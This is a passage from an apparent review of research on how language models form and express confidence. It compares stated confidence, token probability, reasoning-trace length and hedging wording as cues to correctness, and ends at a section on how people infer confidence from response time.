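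In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later choose between showing the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. For token probability, the difference was only 0.02. Four reasoning models also showed the gap for stated confidence.

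This gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. A model that withholds every answer it rates below some level will make choices that closely match its ratings, whether or not the ratings are accurate. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but was close to chance at predicting whether the answer was right.

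This result changes how we should interpret the 38% of variance from the earlier study, because much of what stated confidence contains beyond token probability may be a readiness to commit to an answer rather than additional insight into whether it is correct. A model could have separate signals for answering and for confidence (a second-order structure) and still be poor at evaluating its answers. These tests mostly used multiple-choice questions, where token probability works especially well, so stated confidence might add more when the model writes its own answer.

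### When the stated number is far too high

A large difference between stated confidence and token probability is not by itself evidence that they have different sources, because a model might add 40 points to its token probability every time.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five small open models on hard exam questions with ten options each. The models got between 16% and 29% of the questions right, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than their token probability. On four easier sets of questions, neither stated confidence nor token probability was consistently better calibrated.

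Part of the excess confidence may come from a general tendency to state high numbers. Zhao and colleagues traced overconfidence in two small models to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Steering ten of these reduced the expected calibration error from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other. Lower stated confidence alone could explain these reductions, so they do not show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

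Cases where token probability and stated confidence move in different directions are more informative about the sources of each. In one conversational test of Qwen2.5-7B, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that token probability rose while stated confidence did not on 172 of 200 trivia questions. Stated confidence fell in 51 cases. The two measures also disagreed in other models, but not in this exact pattern.

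### Newer and larger models

Steering and patching require access to a model's activations, so these experiments used open models. For closed models, outside researchers rely mainly on the text the models generate.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer particular questions. This judgment is more like people's feeling of knowing than like confidence in a given answer. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said they could answer.

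Moran and Whiting tested whether models' confidence reflected their own particular abilities by looking at questions that one model said it could answer and another said it could not. The more confident model was hardly more likely to do better, and this small advantage disappeared when they controlled for the models' overall accuracy. A model's judgments predicted another model's performance about as well as they predicted its own. Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but only because the reasoning models tried to solve the problems before saying whether they could.

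These judgments could therefore come from a general sense of which questions are hard for language models, so stated confidence in an answer may also depend partly on how well known the subject is. This is consistent with the experiment with supplied wrong answers, in which confidence changed even though the question stayed the same, because a model could start from how hard the question looks and then adjust for how well the answer fits.

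*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on the unusual task of judging which text had a teenage author. The stated confidence of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a correlation of only 0.12 with whether its answers were right. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o the correlation was negative, so they tended to be more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100 and varied too little between answers to be informative. The models may have lacked any useful sign of whether they were right on this task, and the results may not apply to factual questions.

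## Reasoning length: the nearest thing a model has to response time

People tend to be less sure of answers that took them longer. A language model also takes longer over some questions than others, but "longer" can mean more time, more computation or more text.

A model's response time in seconds depends on the hardware and on how many other people are using it. A reasoning trace of 3,000 tokens takes a minute at 50 tokens per second and 20 seconds at 150. A model normally has no clock and works from the same text at either speed, so its confidence cannot depend on how many seconds the trace took.

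A standard language model uses roughly the same amount of computation for each token, because every token passes through the same layers whether the question is easy or hard. The amount rises somewhat as the text grows, since the model has more earlier tokens to attend to. A model that answers immediately in one word therefore cannot use much more computation on a hard question than on an easy one of the same length.

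The length of a model's reasoning trace is the closest counterpart to response time, though not an exact one. It varies with the problem, and it roughly measures total computation because each token takes about the same amount. The model could in principle use this length as a cue, since the trace is part of the text it draws on when it writes its answer. But a model keeps no running count of its tokens, so it would have to estimate how much it had written. Users can also often set how much a model reasons, which can lengthen its traces on easy and hard questions alike.

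### Longer traces, more errors

*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the length of a reasoning trace predicts errors, treating a shorter trace as a sign of higher confidence. The researchers tested six open reasoning models, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion, on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, including medical, exam and trivia questions. All six were versions of Qwen2.5 trained further to reason, so the researchers could compare them with models without this training.

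Length was a weak signal before reasoning training. Afterwards, its average AUROC was within 0.02 to 0.03 of verbal confidence's. In OpenThinker2-32B, for example, the AUROC for length averaged 0.728, ranging from 0.616 on graduate-level questions to 0.810 on trivia. The probability of the model's whole output did only slightly better, at 0.744.

Combining length with verbal confidence usually worked better than using either alone. The researchers rescaled both to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with shorter traces scoring higher, then added them. Suppose two answers both have a verbal confidence of 90%, and the model's traces average 2,500 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,500. If one answer took 1,000 tokens and the other 4,000, their length scores are +1 and −1, so the sum ranks the first answer higher. The researchers tested the sum with the four larger models,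 ten datasets and three ways of asking for confidence, and it did better than either measure alone in 110 of the 120 cases.

Longer reasoning may predict errors because hard problems both need more steps and cause more errors. Devic and colleagues tested this explanation on OpenThinker2, using 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty. Among problems with the same rating, length still predicted errors better than chance. But GPT-4o's ratings are only a rough guide to how hard a problem is for OpenThinker2, so problems with the same rating could still differ in difficulty.

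Training might also create the link artificially. GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, divides the reward or penalty for an answer by the answer's length. A penalty of 1 comes to 0.01 per token for a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only 0.001 per token for one of 1,000. Training therefore favors longer answers when the model is wrong and shorter ones when it is right. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a variant that leaves out the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant. The division is therefore not necessary for the effect, although both gains were small.

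The extra words in a long reasoning trace do not seem to cause the errors themselves. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.252 between length and accuracy in ordinary traces from a small Qwen3 model. When the researchers compared traces that followed the same plan and differed only in how fully they spelled it out, the correlation fell to about zero. Length predicts errors because of what causes it, such as a hard problem or an approach that was not working.

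### Is reasoning training necessary?

Devic and colleagues concluded that reasoning training fundamentally changes how length relates to correctness. Althoubi, whose study of repeated errors also measured length, disagrees. On 500 competition mathematics problems, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 in four reasoning models and 0.878 in four models that answered without a reasoning trace. The highest value, 0.929, came from Gemma-3-27B, which Althoubi describes as having had no reasoning training.

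Two of the four models without traces were Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off, so they had been through reasoning training too. Only the results from the two Gemma models can show that length predicts errors without reasoning training, but one clear case is enough to show that such training isn't necessary.

Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format. Length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on mathematics problems with open answers, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, where length varied less. Format can't be the whole explanation, because two of Devic and colleagues' datasets were trivia questions with open answers, and length was a weak signal on these too before reasoning training. The strength of the signal probably depends on whether a model writes out its working. A model without reasoning training may do so for a mathematics problem but not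 for a trivia question, so its trivia answers would vary little in length.

Length was also the signal that generalized worst to other kinds of problem. Its AUROC was between 0.079 and 0.220 lower on Althoubi's four other datasets than on the 500 mathematics problems, and it dropped in all eight models. Part of the drop is probably due to format, since two of the four datasets were multiple-choice, where lucky guesses limit how well any signal can do. Choosing a cutoff is also difficult, because a trace of 2,000 tokens might be long enough to suggest an error on a trivia question but unusually short for an olympiad problem. AUROC within one dataset does not capture this difficulty.

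### Length inside other confidence scores

Because length predicts errors, a score can look like a good measure of uncertainty when it mostly measures length. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *U-Space*, using three newer reasoning models: Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1. On each of four datasets, the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one. The researchers sorted each model's answers by length into ten groups, calculated the AUROC within each group and averaged the results.

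| Score | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Average uncertainty about the next token | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| TokUR, which disturbs the model's parameters slightly and measures the effect | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| U-Lens, the researchers' own score | 0.711 | 0.693 |

The score in the first row had to fall, because answers within a group hardly differ in length, so the other rows are more informative. TokUR looked like the best of the established scores, but it lost about half of its advantage over chance when answers were compared only with others of similar length, while semantic entropy lost little.

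*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined methods that discard traces with low token confidence and found that, in the traces it examined, much of what they detected was length. But a similar score based on token confidence lost only 0.018 in Braun and colleagues' test, so the overlap between token confidence and length seems to depend on the models, the problems and the exact score.

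### Does a model's confidence depend on length?

All of this concerns how valid length is as a cue. There is less evidence on whether models use it.

Studies differ on how closely reasoning length tracks confidence. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found a strong negative correlation between reasoning length and final confidence on tasks with more than one solution, while Devic and colleagues found that length and verbal confidence were only loosely related. Neither result separates the effect of length from that of difficulty, which could lower a model's confidence independently of length.

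Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, found almost no link between the length of a model's reasoning trace and its confidence. They gave seven models 21,500 multiple-choice questions and measured confidence both as the probability of the chosen option after the trace and the words "So, the answer is", and as the model's own rating from 1 to 10. They then estimated how much each measure changed with the logarithm of trace length. Most estimates were close to zero, and some were positive while others were negative.

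In further runs, Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid or use certain phrases. This also changed the length of the traces, and avoiding the phrases made them considerably shorter. Yet average confidence was nearly the same for short and long traces in every condition.

The option probabilities had little room to fall, so this result may not mean that models ignore length. Ozaki and colleagues report that the models were overconfident throughout, so each model's average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. For the five reasoning models, that is between about 92% and 99%. The probabilities also barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60 before any change to the wording, so they probably would not have responded to length even if it were a sign of errors.

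Reasoning itself may raise an answer's token probability. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Each model reasoned and answered several times in one conversation, with the earlier rounds still in view. After a single round, the answer's probability rose to almost 100%, although the model did not become more accurate. A single trace that builds toward a conclusion has the same effect, but weaker. A long trace could therefore raise the answer's probability even when its length is a sign of trouble.

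### Making a trace longer without changing the answer

The better test is to change only the length of the reasoning, as Kiani and colleagues tried to change only people's decision time with reversed dots. Braun and colleagues came closest to this with Gemma 4 and 24 short factual questions, such as "What color is snow?" They first had the model answer with an empty reasoning trace. They then inserted up to about 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3, 4" and so on) into the trace, followed by the same answer. At each of 100 lengths, they checked that the model would still give this answer.

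Scores that add up uncertainty over every token rose with the padding, because each number added a little more. Scores that average over tokens moved toward the value for counting, which is very predictable. Both changes come from the scoring formulas and do not show that the model became more or less sure.

Braun and colleagues also took a more relevant measure from inside the model. They had identified patterns in its activations that correspond to words of doubt, such as "ambiguous" and "questionable", and they measured how strong these patterns were at the end of the trace. The strength changed modestly at first and then leveled off, however much counting they added. These patterns do have some influence on what the model writes. In a separate experiment, strengthening such patterns made a model's output more hesitant and less confident.

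This is some evidence that length alone has little effect on a model's internal signs of doubt. But the researchers did not ask Gemma 4 how sure it was, so the experiment does not test stated confidence. The questions were also so easy that there may have been no doubt to increase. Counting is plainly irrelevant to the color of snow, so a model might discount it, as people may have discounted the slow mouse in Stewart and colleagues' experiments.

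A stronger experiment would lengthen the trace with relevant reasoning. Using matched traces like those in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, a researcher could give a model a short and a long version of the same plan, follow both with the same answer, and ask for its confidence each time. Lower confidence after the long version would be good evidence that the model uses length as a cue.

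### Why a valid cue might go unused

To judge its confidence from the length of its reasoning, a model would need a normal length to compare it with. People have years of experience with their own speed, but a model usually starts each conversation without a record of its other traces. It could have learned during training how long its traces tend to be for different kinds of problem, but rewarding only right answers doesn't encourage it to connect length with confidence. Training that rewards accurate confidence could teach that connection.

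A model might also have no need for length, because the trace contains more direct evidence, such as a failed check or two conflicting results. If its stated confidence fully reflected that evidence, length would be redundant. But Devic and colleagues found that adding length to verbal confidence helped in 110 of 120 cases, which suggests that length provides information the stated confidence does not.

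However, some of that gain may come from rounding. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, Skywork-OR1, one of the models tested, gave only multiples of five, and it used 85 and 95 especially often. Many right and wrong answers therefore had the same stated confidence, and length can improve the AUROC just by putting these tied answers in a better order. The model might have internally represented the longer of two attempts as less reliable, but lost that difference when it rounded its confidence in both to 85.

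### Do people and models take longer over the same problems?

Even if models don't use length as people use time, the same difficulties could still affect both. In 2025 Andrea de Varda and colleagues reported that, across seven reasoning tasks, reasoning models produce longer traces on problems that take people longer. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalyzed their data to examine whether successful or failed attempts at the same problem last longer, in both people and models.

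The main test used 400 visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule for transforming a grid and produces the result. People made 4,091 attempts. For five reasoning models, the rank correlation between trace length and people's average time on a puzzle was positive but modest, between 0.16 and 0.30. The correlation was −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3, which does not write a separate reasoning trace.

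People and models differed within the same puzzle. The table shows this comparison for the puzzles and two other tasks, with Wang's logarithmic estimates converted to percentages.

| Task | People: successful attempts compared with failed ones | Models: successful attempts compared with failed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Physical and social intuition | 11% longer (could be chance) | 28% shorter |
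| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On the puzzles, the gap between people and models was also clear when Wang analyzed both groups together (a difference of 0.66 log units, 95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.81). The relational reasoning result is much less certain. In the separate analyses shown in the table, successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both groups. But when Wang analyzed the groups together on the 58 problems they shared, the models' successful attempts were about 39% shorter than their failed ones. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, too few to settle which estimate is right.

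The puzzle comparison also has limits. Each model attempted each puzzle once, so a success and a failure on the same puzzle always come from different models. The four models with the most data solved only 5% to 20% of the puzzles that Wang could score. The human data do not identify who made each attempt. Careful people may take longer and succeed more often, in which case the result would be weak evidence of how any one person's time relates to success.

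### Giving up and carrying on

Wang's explanation is that people often give up early on puzzles they will not solve, while models keep going. People's edits to the grid partly support this. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had 79, so some people stopped early and others worked hard without success. Accounting for the number of edits cut the link between time and success by about half.

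In terms of costs and benefits, another step is worth taking if

expected gain from the step − cost of the step > 0.

Suppose another minute would raise someone's chance of solving a puzzle by two percentage points, and a solution is worth 50 cents to them. The extra minute is then worth one cent, and most people would stop. A model would continue if it had learned to treat further reasoning as worthwhile, or if its training had penalized extra tokens only slightly. Wang's data fit this account but do not test it, because they don't show what people and models expected to gain by continuing or what they counted against it.

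Because of this difference, a long trace was a strong sign that a model had failed, while people could have learned almost nothing about their accuracy from how long they took. People spent less time on easier puzzles and solved them more often, but on any given puzzle their successful attempts took longer than their failed ones. These two tendencies nearly canceled out, so failed attempts were only 0.10 standard deviations shorter overall than successful ones on a logarithmic scale. In the four models with the most data, failed traces were 1.47 to 3.13 standard deviations longer than successful ones.

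This resembles Koriat and colleagues' distinction between the time a problem requires and the time people choose to spend on it. A short attempt can mean that the puzzle was easy, which should raise confidence, or that the person gave up, which should lower it. The person usually knows which happened, but a researcher can't tell from response times alone.

DeepSeek-V3 also wrote more on the relational problems when it was wrong, by 1.41 standard deviations. This fits Althoubi's finding that length and error are linked even without a reasoning trace.

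### Does a shared pattern mean a shared process?

Wang summarizes the dispute that De Varda and colleagues' result started. Marin Dujmović objected that a correlation in behavior does not establish that people and models solve problems by similar mechanisms. Ivan Vankov and colleagues pointed out that raising a model's reasoning effort barely changed its accuracy on five of six tasks. Yi Hu argued that the tokens in a trace may not reflect how much thinking a problem takes, since training can reward a model for producing a certain kind of text. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation is a regularity worth explaining, and left open what process produces it.

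Dujmović's point seems right and is largely accepted in the reply. Almost any solver that works step by step will take longer on a problem with more steps. Vankov and colleagues' finding is less damaging to the correlation itself, because a model can write more about harder problems even if forcing it to write more would not help it solve them.

*Performative Thinking?* challenges the idea that length reflects difficulty. The researchers trained models from scratch to solve mazes by writing out a trace of the steps in a standard search algorithm. The number of steps the algorithm needs exactly measures each maze's complexity. The models often wrote very long traces for trivial mazes with no obstacles, and sometimes never reached a solution. Trace length was related to complexity mainly for mazes close to the training examples, and only loosely for mazes unlike them. This suggests that the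 models were approximately recalling traces instead of adapting their work to the problem.

These models learned by imitating an algorithm's steps, so the result may not carry over to large models trained with reinforcement learning to reach right answers. The result also matters less for judging confidence than for claims about thinking, because an unfamiliar problem may be hard for a model even if it needs few steps. A long trace would then be a useful sign that the answer may be wrong, even though it wouldn't measure the problem's complexity.

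## The wording and content of the reasoning as a cue

When a model states its confidence, it can use the wording and content of its reasoning trace as well as the trace's length. Words such as "wait" and "perhaps" are cues, and so are other answers that the model considered and rejected. For example, two traces may both end in "Canberra", but if one of them first proposed Sydney, that could lower the model's confidence.

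### Phrases that go with high or low confidence

Ozaki and colleagues, whose results on length appear in the previous section, mainly studied wording. They counted the phrases of one to five words in each trace from their seven models and five multiple-choice datasets. They then used regression on these counts to predict confidence, measured as the probability of the chosen option.

The table gives some of the weights for one reasoning model, a version of DeepSeek-R1. A positive weight means that traces with the phrase tended to end in a more probable answer. The phrases look incomplete because the analysis apparently left out common words.

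| Phrase | Weight (standardized) |
|---|---|
| "options hmm" | +2.08 |
| "answer wait let" | +1.54 |
| "option perhaps answer" | +1.48 |
| "stuck" | −3.13 |
| "perhaps" | −3.89 |
| "really stuck" | −8.76 |

Some tentative phrases went with higher confidence, and phrases about checking for mistakes, such as "let check", with lower confidence. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the phrases do not always match human intuition, but many do. "Really stuck" is an obvious sign of trouble, and "perhaps" had a positive weight only as part of certain longer phrases.

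The list also includes "km upstream" (−3.45) and "pythagorean theorem" (−3.56), which describe the problem, not the model's state of mind. The regression must therefore reflect the kind of question as well as the wording. "Answer wait let" might be associated with high confidence only because the model tends to write it on questions it finds easy.

### Opposite instructions with similar effects

To test whether the phrases affect confidence, Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the five phrases with the highest weights and, in a separate run, to use them. If the phrases raise confidence, the two instructions should have opposite effects. The table shows the results for the five reasoning models. Average confidence is again accuracy plus calibration error.

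| Model | Calibration error: normal | Avoid | Use | Average confidence: normal | Avoid | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 96.1% | 94.8% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 95.7% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 92.5% | 88.7% | 90.5% |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 99.4% | 92.8% | 92.3% |
| GPT-oss | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 97.4% | 98.6% | 98.8% |

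In all five models, both instructions moved average confidence in the same direction. This makes more sense if any unusual instruction about wording changes how a model reasons than if the phrases themselves raise confidence. Calibration error fell under both instructions in five of the seven models and rose only slightly in the other two, although Ozaki and colleagues write that using the phrases made the models more overconfident.

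Accuracy also changed, sometimes a lot. Of the two models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5 rose from 27% to 50% when it avoided the phrases, and Phi-4 mini fell from 66% to 25% when it used them. Calibration error can therefore fall because a model gets more answers right, even if it doesn't become less confident. In Qwen3, avoiding the phrases reduced calibration error even though average confidence went up.

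The researchers also made the phrases less probable while the model was writing, without mentioning them in the prompt. A mild penalty reduced calibration error in several models and left accuracy roughly unchanged. This is better evidence that wording matters, but each model still wrote a new trace, so it may have reached its answer differently.

The results may also not fully apply to verbal confidence. When Ozaki and colleagues repeated the regression using the confidence the models stated, the new phrase weights correlated with the old ones at 0.34 to 0.68, depending on phrase length.

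### Editing the trace

There is good evidence that reasoning improves verbal confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that lack reasoning training, or with the same model in non-reasoning mode. The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. Better answers do not explain this, since on one set of trivia questions GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart (57% against 64%), but its confidence had a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

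Yoon and colleagues also stopped the models at several points in their traces and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' confidence generally became more accurate as the trace went on, while the other models showed no consistent improvement. In one example, the model answered "Cleisthenes" at every point. Its confidence rose after it wrote that Cleisthenes had created the Council of 500, fell after it brought up Pericles as an alternative, and rose again after it ruled him out.

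They then edited the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, another version of DeepSeek-R1, and had the model answer again from the edited text. GPT-4.1 did most of the editing, and more than 90% of the edits that the researchers checked by hand met their criteria. These are the results for 1,000 trivia questions.

| Trace | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
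| Without the closing discussion of confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without words of doubt, such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Editing the traces is a much better test of cue use than telling a model how to write, because the questions stayed the same and accuracy hardly changed between versions. The model's stated confidence must depend partly on the words of doubt and the alternatives in its trace. When the words of doubt were removed, its stated confidence was almost always either 95% or 65%, and it became more overconfident.

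However, removing the words of doubt raised the AUROC, both on these questions and on a second set. Those words had brought the model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy without helping it tell right answers from wrong ones. The alternatives may have had a similar effect. GPT-4.1 edited only the part of the trace before the closing discussion of confidence, so the second row may be the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, removing the alternatives lowered the AUROC by 0.029 on these questions and raised it by 0.010 on the second set. Removing them also shortened the trace, which could have had its own effect.

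Models without reasoning training also became better calibrated when they imitated three sample traces from a reasoning model. GLM-4's calibration error fell from 0.150 to 0.029. But making reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" to the end of their traces did not reliably help, so the content of a trace seems to matter more than its length.

### A reader who sees only the trace

If a model bases its confidence on its reasoning trace, another reader should be able to reach a similar judgment from the trace. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this with the same DeepSeek model and 270 questions. Without a trace, the model's verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. On the factual questions, a trace of about 200 tokens raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, although accuracy barely changed (51% and 53%).

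A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then read the traces:

1. It listed every answer that the trace mentioned.
2. It predicted which of them DeepSeek would give as its final answer, with a probability for each.
3. The researchers used the entropy of these probabilities as the reader's uncertainty score.

With traces of about 3,400 tokens, the reader's score had an AUROC of 0.841 for DeepSeek's answers, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. Podolak and Verma suggest that this confidence might merely summarize the alternatives in the trace. If so, DeepSeek would need no private access to its own workings to produce it, and anyone who read the trace would have the same evidence.

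The experiment shows that this is possible, but not that it happens. The two scores were about equally accurate overall, but their rank correlation was only 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful. The prompt had also told DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence, so its traces contained remarks such as "I'm pretty confident about that". These could help the reader even if DeepSeek didn't base its own judgment on them.

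Podolak and Verma go further and conclude that the model has no usable sense of uncertainty until it has written out alternatives. That seems too strong, because the experiments on Gemma showed that other models form confidence internally without written reasoning.

Still, private information may not add much. Moran and Whiting asked models 20 times whether they could answer each question and used the share of "yes" replies as a confidence score. A simple classifier that read the question and the model's reasoning about its confidence did about as well as this score, or better, on three of six question sets. The average judgment of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own score did in all but one case, where the two were nearly equal.

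### When confidence responds little to the trace

Other models seem to use their traces less. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, studied models that answer questions about images. They replaced one part of a trace at a time and measured how often the model's confidence stayed nearly the same. The second model in the table is the first with extra training to make its confidence more accurate.

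| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B: confidence nearly unchanged | With confidence training |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Final answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Replacing the reasoning in a trace noticeably changed the original model's confidence in about four out of five cases. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that confidence is largely independent of the trace is therefore too strong for the reasoning itself.

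They also measured the models' confidence just before expressions of hesitation, such as "let me recheck", and again after the sentence that followed. In the original model, confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases, and neither model's confidence systematically fell. This could be because a model often resolves a doubt as soon as it has expressed it.

The extra training raised the average AUROC from 0.537 to 0.764 but made confidence less responsive to the reasoning trace. A model can evidently learn to judge its answers better while relying less on its own reasoning. The model may have learned which questions are hard.

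### Hesitation as an effect of low confidence

Hesitant wording may cause low confidence, but it could also result from it. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested this by steering three models with 32 billion parameters each. They asked a model for its confidence each time it proposed an answer in its trace, and derived the steering pattern from these ratings.

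Adding this pattern just after a proposed answer made the model 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to continue with a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm". Subtracting it made such words 36 to 42 points more likely. When the models were steered toward low confidence while rewriting a proposed answer, they often worded it more hesitantly or abandoned it.

When the researchers replaced a firm final proposal with a hesitant one, the model became more likely to reconsider. The effect was about as large as that of steering at half strength. Hesitant wording can therefore prolong low confidence as well as reflect it.

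Reconsidering rarely changed the answer, though. Between 84% and 89% of traces proposed only one answer, but typically proposed it five to nine times. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) similarly found that "wait" and "but" were common before and after the point where a model settled on its answer. An observer who treats every "wait" as a change of answer will overestimate how unsettled the model is.

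### Weighing doubts against checks

A doubt matters less if the model goes on to check it. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, therefore score a trace by

number of hedges / (number of checks + 1),

where hedges are words such as "perhaps" and checks are phrases such as "let me verify". A trace with six hedges and one check scores 3, while one with six hedges and five checks scores 1. Higher scores mean more doubt. The lists of phrases differ between models, and a program builds them from 90 traces without needing to know which answers are right.

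They tested the ratio on seven models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, alone and in combination with verbal confidence.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ratio and verbal confidence | 0.790 |
| Trace length and verbal confidence | 0.775 |
| Ratio alone | 0.751 |
| Verbal confidence alone | 0.745 |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers | 0.741 |
| Trace length alone | 0.696 |

The ratio clearly added information to verbal confidence, so verbal confidence did not fully reflect the doubts in the models' own traces. But the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, so the ratio may be no better than trace length when combined with verbal confidence.

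The most useful traces were the quarter that contained no hedges. Their answers were right 96.1% of the time, compared with about 80% for all answers. Pandey and colleagues rechecked the 54 apparent errors in this group and attributed 46 of them to grading problems or ambiguous questions, which would raise the figure to 99.4%. They did not recheck the answers graded as right, so the higher figure may be too high. The share of traces without hedges ranged from 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both of which provide only summaries of their reasoning.

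Some independent evidence suggests that following up on a doubt matters. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) used 500 traces to predict whether answers were right. Moves from exploring ideas to monitoring progress or analyzing the problem again were among the strongest signs of a right answer.

### Which habits go with right answers

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label nine behaviors in 15,282 traces from 15 models. For each behavior, they subtracted the accuracy of traces without it from the accuracy of traces with it. They also had Qwen3-4B attempt each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared attempts at the same problem. The table gives both differences in percentage points. The first difference covers only the text-based models.

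| Behavior in the trace | All questions | Attempts at the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty matches the strength of the reasoning | +80 | +31 |
| Corrects itself | +12 | +27 |
| Considers alternatives | +1 | +5 |
| Expresses doubt | −14 | +1 |

The first row is probably inflated because GPT-4o had the correct answer when it labeled the traces, so it was unlikely to rate a confident trace as appropriately certain if the trace's answer was wrong.

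Across different questions, reasoning that expressed doubt ended in a wrong answer more often, but among attempts at the same question it did not. Expressed doubt therefore seems to be mainly a sign that the question is hard. Like response time, it can still be a useful cue for a judge who doesn't know how hard the question is. Self-correction, by contrast, was a better cue to which attempt at a problem had succeeded than to which problems were easy.

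Reasoning models corrected themselves, considered alternatives and expressed doubt far more often than comparable models without reasoning training, but their certainty did not match the strength of their reasoning any more often. Rewarding right answers may therefore lead models to deliberate more visibly without making that deliberation a better guide to confidence.

A prompt can also make a model express more doubt. When Nyandwi and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, the share of reasoning traces that expressed doubt rose from 55% to 98% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 85% to 80%. Someone who trusted only traces without doubt would then have rejected nearly every answer, although four out of five were right.

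## What people infer from how long someone else, or an AI, takes to answer

People rarely see someone else's reasoning written out, but they can usually notice how long an answer took. They can use their own response time to judge how hard a question is for other people, and someone else's to judge how sure that person is. For example, if Ana needs eight seconds to think of the capital of Australia, she may conclude that few of her friends would know it. If she then asks Ben and he answers after eight seconds, she may conclude that he is unsure.

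### Using one's own time to guess what others know

In one test of the first inference, 128 people estimated what percentage of other participants would know the answers to 40 trivia questions. Half answered each question just before estimating, and the other half made all their estimates before answering any questions.

When people took longer to answer a question, they estimated that fewer others would know the answer. This link was stronger among those who answered before estimating. Their estimates were also more accurate, correlating on average 0.65 with the share of people who actually knew each answer, compared with 0.57 in the group that estimated first. The order was assigned at random, so people apparently used their experience of answering. But answering also showed them whether they could produce an answer, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of time.

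A later experiment in the series included questions that many people get wrong in the same way, such as which restaurant chain had the most locations (Subway, though many people said McDonald's). People who learned the right answers before estimating what others would know no longer relied on how quickly they had answered these questions themselves. People who did not learn the right answers still expected others to know the answers they had given quickly.

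In this series of three experiments, no participant saw or heard how long anyone else took to answer. The experiments therefore don't show that people judge speakers by their response time, although researchers sometimes cite them as evidence of this.

### Pauses in conversation

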